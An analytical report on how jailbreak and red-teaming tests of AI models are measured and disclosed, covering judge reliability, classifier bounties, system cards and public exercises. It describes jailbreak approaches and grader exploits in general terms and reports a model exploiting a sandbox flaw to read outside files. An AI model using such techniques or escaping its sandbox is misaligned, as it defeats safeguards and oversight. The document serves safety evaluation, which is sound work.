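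The 83% figure comes from tests at a temperature of 2.0, far above normal, where models tend to produce incoherent text that a judge can mistake for compliance. Some of the 160 requests labeled harmful were in fact harmless, such as one about how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test under more ordinary conditions, sending 50 AdvBench requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8. Every request succeeded at least once according to the refusal-phrase judge. That share fell to 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with the judge using Souly and colleagues' criteria, and about 42% in a manual review, which relied on one researcher's own sense of what counted as a success. The measured success rate of plain repetition therefore depends heavily on the judge.

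Changing the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded for 64% of requests, and another attack, DeepInception, succeeded for 32%. The rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception got one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five answers, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

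### Two equally safe systems with different scores

Two tests can use the same requests, the same number of tries and the same judge, and their rates can still be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers half of the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Their figures imply the following counts for 100 answers per system.

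| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge counts as harmful | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless answers that the judge counts as harmful | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Reported success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge. Testing a million answers would make both figures more precise, but they would still be wrong.

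Testers can correct the rates if people label a sample of each system's answers as harmful or harmless. Testers subtract the share of harmless answers that the judge flags from the reported rate, then divide the result by the share of harmful answers it flags minus the share of harmless ones it flags. The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for System B. Papers often give only the judge's overall accuracy, which isn't enough for this correction.

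Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this error on other models. In the same study, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with jailbreak success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a ChatGPT judge, with rates of 64% and 36%.

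### How reliable the judges are

Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with people on 1,361 answers, using the median of five people's scores for each answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average. It also tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order from people, with a rank correlation of −0.39, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The researchers' own judge scored the answers 0.01 too high on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

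The refusal-phrase judge may perform so poorly because jailbreaks that get past refusals also tend to make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that has no safety training and doesn't refuse requests. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. A judge that counts non-refusals therefore overrates those jailbreaks.

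*A Coin Flip for Safety* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about model judges. The study collected 6,642 human labels for answers to five kinds of attack and found that four well-known judges were right only slightly more than half the time. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, had shown almost no average bias in Souly and colleagues' comparison.

The two studies asked the judges to assess different kinds of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the easy refusals. The low accuracy therefore applies to doubtful cases rather than to model answers in general. Those cases can decide an attack's success rate when one flagged answer counts as a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack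 collects up to 10,000 answers per request, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake.

Using several judges has limited benefit because they often make the same errors. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but usually contradicted the human labels. *PandaGuard* (2025) found only moderate agreement between model judges. Superficial features can also mislead them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points.

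High agreement between judges can also be partly due to chance. Larsen's two model judges agreed on 89.1% of labels, but most of the answers were refusals, which makes chance agreement more likely. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.62. This implies that two judges labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time.

Similar totals are even weaker evidence. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) calls its human and model judgments closely consistent because people marked 136 of 300 answers as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. They probably agreed on most answers, but the same totals would be possible even if they had never marked the same answer as unsafe.

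Human judgment is the usual standard for all these comparisons, but people don't always agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers reviewed 90 of their hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them. But everyone used the same definition of harm, which counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions in it would never work. Souly and colleagues instead judged whether the answer was useful to an attacker. The Scots Gaelic answers could easily have been harmful by the first definition but not the second. In *STAR*, people also disagreed about hateful content depending on whether it targeted their own group.

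Evaluators can disagree about whether a request asks for something prohibited. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities that OpenAI prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against the policy probably in force at the time. They found that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as generate campaign materials, so it could answer yes without generating any.

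### Tests that need no rate

A red teamer could object that most of this is irrelevant to their work, since a single success proves that a model can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, describing such testing as a kind of "existence proof" that can reveal problems nobody had thought of. They mainly criticize people who compare rates.

A tester who wants only one example of a harmful answer still needs the model's complete answer and a sound judgment of how harmful it is. The printed Scots Gaelic example was supposed to show that GPT-4 could give dangerous instructions, but it failed to do so because the full answers were less harmful than their opening lines suggested. Anyone who uses such examples to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a repair has made attacks rarer, also needs results that can be repeated and compared.

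A written procedure guarantees little if it counts the wrong thing. One complete transcript of a chatbot giving usable instructions for a crime is better evidence of a weakness than a 96% success rate made up largely of translated requests.

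## What tests of deployed systems cover and disclose

When a company tests its own product, outsiders see only what it publishes about the tests. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and gathered public information about six exercises: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of its first two Claude models, and the 2023 event at DEF CON.

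The exercises differed widely in who attacked the systems and for how long. Some developers picked experts, some used paid crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some used language models. Crowdworkers and visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers kept testing for six or seven months before release. People with little time tended to return to whatever quickly produced harmful answers, so subjects that took longer to attack may not have been tested.

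Developers gave specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and in one of these they released all 38,961 attacks. None published the complete cost. All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. That may mean the problems were fixable, but Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. They also point out that a company's own testers may never recommend stopping a release, and that outside testers who would recommend it usually can't enforce it.

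In every case in the review, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But Feffer and colleagues thought that presenting red teaming as the answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer, such as which version of the model they tested, what resources the testers had, and whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. They also wanted reports to name any important risks that the team knowingly left out. Readers would learn a lot about coverage from such a list, which would take little effort to write.

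### Microsoft's hundred products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes the team's method, which is partly written down. Team members start from a possible real-world harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They record each finding under the same headings: the system, the person they were imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The tester still chooses which attack to try.

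In one operation, the team combined this freedom with counting. The testers had a hunch that an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes, so they wrote prompts about people at work without specifying anyone's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand, which let them calculate a rate. With 50 images, the margin of error on such a rate can be as large as 14 percentage points in either direction, so the test can detect a strong bias but not a slight one.

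The team also tests more than the model itself. In a video-processing product, the testers found an outdated component that let an attacker reach the company's internal resources by uploading a malicious file. A team that only typed prompts would have missed this ordinary software flaw. Other testers worked with psychologists and doctors on how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress, and were still writing guidelines on the subject.

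The report describes five operations in some detail but doesn't give the hours spent or the number of failures found. It shows what kinds of failure exist, but not how common they are or how many products held up well. For the image generator, it includes four sample pictures and no totals. The team would probably reply that it wasn't trying to compare products, since other groups at Microsoft run the benchmarks. The report leaves open how red teams should standardise their reports, and warns that individual frameworks are often too restrictive.

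### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic has published much more about its tests of one safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that check what a user sends to a model and what the model writes back, and block anything that appears to give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote rules about what to allow and forbid, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them.

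Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary on the company's website, gives the results of two tests. Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets the model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject, and then invited the public to try. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker without expertise would need reliable help at many steps.

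| | Paid test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question, of 13,960 users |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 (over 10,000 for all users) |
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Forbidden questions | ten | eight, all on chemical weapons |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, and one borderline case |
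| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The public probably attacked a different system from the one the experts had failed to break, so its success does not show that it outperformed them. The prototype in the paid test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it easier to defend but far too cautious to sell. Anthropic then developed a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and the public challenge appears to have used this later design.

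Luck could explain the difference even if the systems were identical. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 4,720-hour test would still find none about 28% of the time. The first result was therefore weaker evidence of safety than "thousands of hours" suggests.

The rate was probably not constant either. Nobody passed all eight levels of the public challenge in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, perhaps because they had learned from earlier attempts or because Anthropic had announced prizes on the third day. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it would have reported a second test without a universal jailbreak.

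The headline result, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, also depended on the success criterion and left out partial successes. Willison, writing on a personal weblog, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a gap. Sharma and colleagues did publish the partial successes. Testers submitted 113 reports, nine of which contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest.

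Some of the testers' best work exposed flaws in the test itself. The most successful reports mainly exploited the automated grader, by rewording a harmful question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that contained enough of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because the software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged it. In the public challenge, the grader refused to grade about 1% of the submissions. The researchers probably could not have listed these problems in a written plan, but they could diagnose them because they had kept records.

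### Failures per million queries

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported how often paid testers found serious attacks on several designs. An attack counted as serious if it drew out at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives on more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 such attacks on the older design in 695,000 queries, or about 19 per million. They found two in 226,000 queries on a newer design, which judges each answer together with the question, and five in 569,000 on a version of it that needs less compute, both about nine per million.

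Rates like these are more informative than a statement that nobody succeeded, but they are based on few events. If the older design and the first of the newer ones were equally weak, the newer one would have two or fewer of their combined 15 weaknesses by chance about a quarter of the time. Pooling the two newer designs lowers that probability to about 8%. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between tests.

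Cunningham and colleagues also report how long the attacks took. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all the questions, taking 27 hours each on average by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the first newer design did so, and it took 100 hours. Such figures suit the approach of Microsoft's team, which assumes that a determined attacker can break any system and so aims to make an attack take more resources than it is worth.

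The most revealing result, reported in a footnote, is that experts outside the programme found a universal jailbreak for the cheaper design, with a lot of effort and automated tools, although the paid testers had found none. The 569,000 queries had evidently not covered the approaches those experts used. For the final design, which refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, the researchers again report no universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours of testing. That is well under half the estimated length of the 2025 paid test, and the outside experts' success against the cheaper design is a good reason not to read too much into the new result.

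All these tests covered only chatbots and a short list of questions about weapons. They give some evidence of how hard it is to get weapons information from a chatbot, but none about fraud, self-harm or agents that delete the wrong files.

### System cards in 2026

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in system cards, reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed and an adaptive jailbreak test, both run on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the product. The results therefore cover only the model's own resistance to jailbreaks. The whole product should be harder to break, but the reader can't infer by how much.

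For the fixed test, OpenAI had attacker programs write prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that would jailbreak its earlier models. Astra did much better than those models, but OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison favours Astra because the prompts were designed to defeat the earlier models. OpenAI also took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training, to check that the model hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

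The adaptive test is more demanding. The attacker converses with the model, changes strategy after each answer and gets a stated number of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attempts, which avoids comparing one try with hundreds. In a separate account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in 12 for the other safeguards to catch.

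The share of prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of 18. But at a 0.21% failure rate, 1,000 independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of at least one success.

OpenAI tells readers not to compare most scores with those in older system cards, because the policies, graders and questions have changed. It has also dropped two prompt injection tests that recent models pass too easily. Six days after publishing the card, it added a warning to the section on the model's own conduct that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Later in September, it corrected the results of a misconfigured health test. Because a system card can change after publication, citations should include the date of the version.

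Anthropic's cards have to describe two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Testing one gives little evidence of how easily someone could misuse the other. Anthropic's card for the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Fable's classifiers detect cybersecurity work and pass it to a weaker model, and that internal and external red teams attacked these safeguards.

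SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 by prompting it shortly after its launch in June 2026. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Outsiders could have judged who was right more easily if a criterion for what counts as a jailbreak had been published in advance. By 1 July, a jailbreak technique had also led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that does not cover other techniques.

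Some findings in these cards come from watching for unexpected behavior and would not fit in a table of success rates. While testing Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but still published it.

Other parts of the cards measure what a model can help people do, and their conclusions rest heavily on expert judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a scientific problem about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished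 in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk.

Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but complained that nobody outside knew what score would have changed it: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." In 2024, Feffer and colleagues had asked whether red teaming was a matter of policy or of vibes. The data have improved a great deal since then, but developers still rely mostly on judgment to get from the data to a decision. They could make that judgment easier to check by committing to a threshold before the test.

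### Exercises open to the public

Kennedy and colleagues think a company's own testers can't cover a system well, because they know too much about it, rely on the developer's list of harms and are too similar to one another. They describe three exercises from late 2024 that recruited testers more widely.

The first exercise, held with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The second ran for three days at a security conference. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first exercise and had them attack office software from four developers. The testers also had to judge whether NIST's list of risks was a useful guide. Few exercises test their own categories in this way. The third, run with a Singapore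 government agency, tested for bias in nine countries and languages.

People from nine countries will probably notice insults and stereotypes that a team in California would not. However, Kennedy and colleagues describe the designs and give few results, so it is unclear how much coverage improved. The organisers could find out by giving an in-house team and a public team the same model and budget, and comparing the types of failure each finds. Choosing the second team by score may also have made it less diverse, because it favoured whatever skills the first event rewarded.

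*To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, at DEF CON in August 2024. The test was meant to produce better evidence than a single shocking answer, so the 495 participants had to show statistically that the model's behaviour departed from its documentation. A panel from the developer's side decided whether to pay them and change the documents.

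Suppose a developer claims in a model's documentation that it refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a tester suspects that it is weaker on requests about medicines. The tester writes 100 harmful requests about medicines and gets ten harmful answers. If the claim were true for medicines, ten or more failures would occur only about 3% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of a flaw. But a tester who had tried 50 subjects and reported only the worst could expect to find one or two results like this by luck. To check that the weakness is real, the tester can choose the subject by trial and error, then write fresh requests about it and count the failures again.

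The format rewards flaws that a tester can repeat many times, so a rare but catastrophic failure might never produce enough cases to count.

### What official guidance asks for

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues noted that the definition did not specify who should do the testing, what resources they should have, or what they should report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

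NIST's voluntary Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks and suggests actions for managing them, including red teaming by experts, members of the public, or a combination of people and AI. It doesn't prescribe a number of attempts or a passing score.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It calls for evaluations that others could reproduce, generally with independent outside evaluators, and for open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour. The code therefore treats systematic and exploratory testing as separate duties.

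In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published principles for testing safeguards against misuse. Under these principles, developers should state what the safeguards have to achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why the evidence is sufficient. The first four steps suit a checklist, but the last depends on the judgment of whoever reads the evidence.

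The guidance can specify the conditions of a test, such as who takes part, what access they have and what they must write down, but not which strange answers are worth investigating. An inspector could check that a developer set aside time for open-ended testing, but would find it much harder to check that the testers used it well.

### The argument over standardisation

Supporters of standardisation want to compare products and hold developers to account. If every company chooses its own questions, grader and number of attempts, a buyer can't tell which model is safer, and a company can stop testing when the results look good. Feffer and colleagues found that red teaming practices vary, and concluded that they need more top-down guidance and requirements. Majumdar and colleagues also want structure after the test. They consider the exercise to be just for show unless an organisation tracks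 each finding, decides how serious it is and checks that the repair hasn't caused new problems.

Opponents fear that testers will fill in forms instead of thinking. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning by the security researchers Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. This concern is serious when a bad result can delay a product, because an engineer who expects a finding to count against the team has a reason to keep quiet about it.

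Standard tests are also predictable, and training a model on the published attacks can raise its score without making it safer in general. Microsoft's team adds that a benchmark can measure only harms that someone has already defined. When models became more persuasive, for example, the team built a demonstration of an automated phone scam because no existing test covered such scams.

These objections apply more to standardizing attacks than to standardizing reports. Testers could still choose what to try if every developer had to publish the basic facts of each test, including the subjects left out. Feffer and colleagues found that developers were reluctant to publish details that might inspire attackers, but the hours spent on a test or its cost would reveal little to them.

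Tests that compare products are harder to keep unpredictable, because a fair comparison needs the same test for every product. One option is to publish the rules and keep the attacks secret. OpenAI's use of an attacker that it kept out of training is a small version of this, although OpenAI both designs and grades the test. An outside body could do this more credibly, but it would have to replace the attacks regularly and employ people who are good at inventing new ones.
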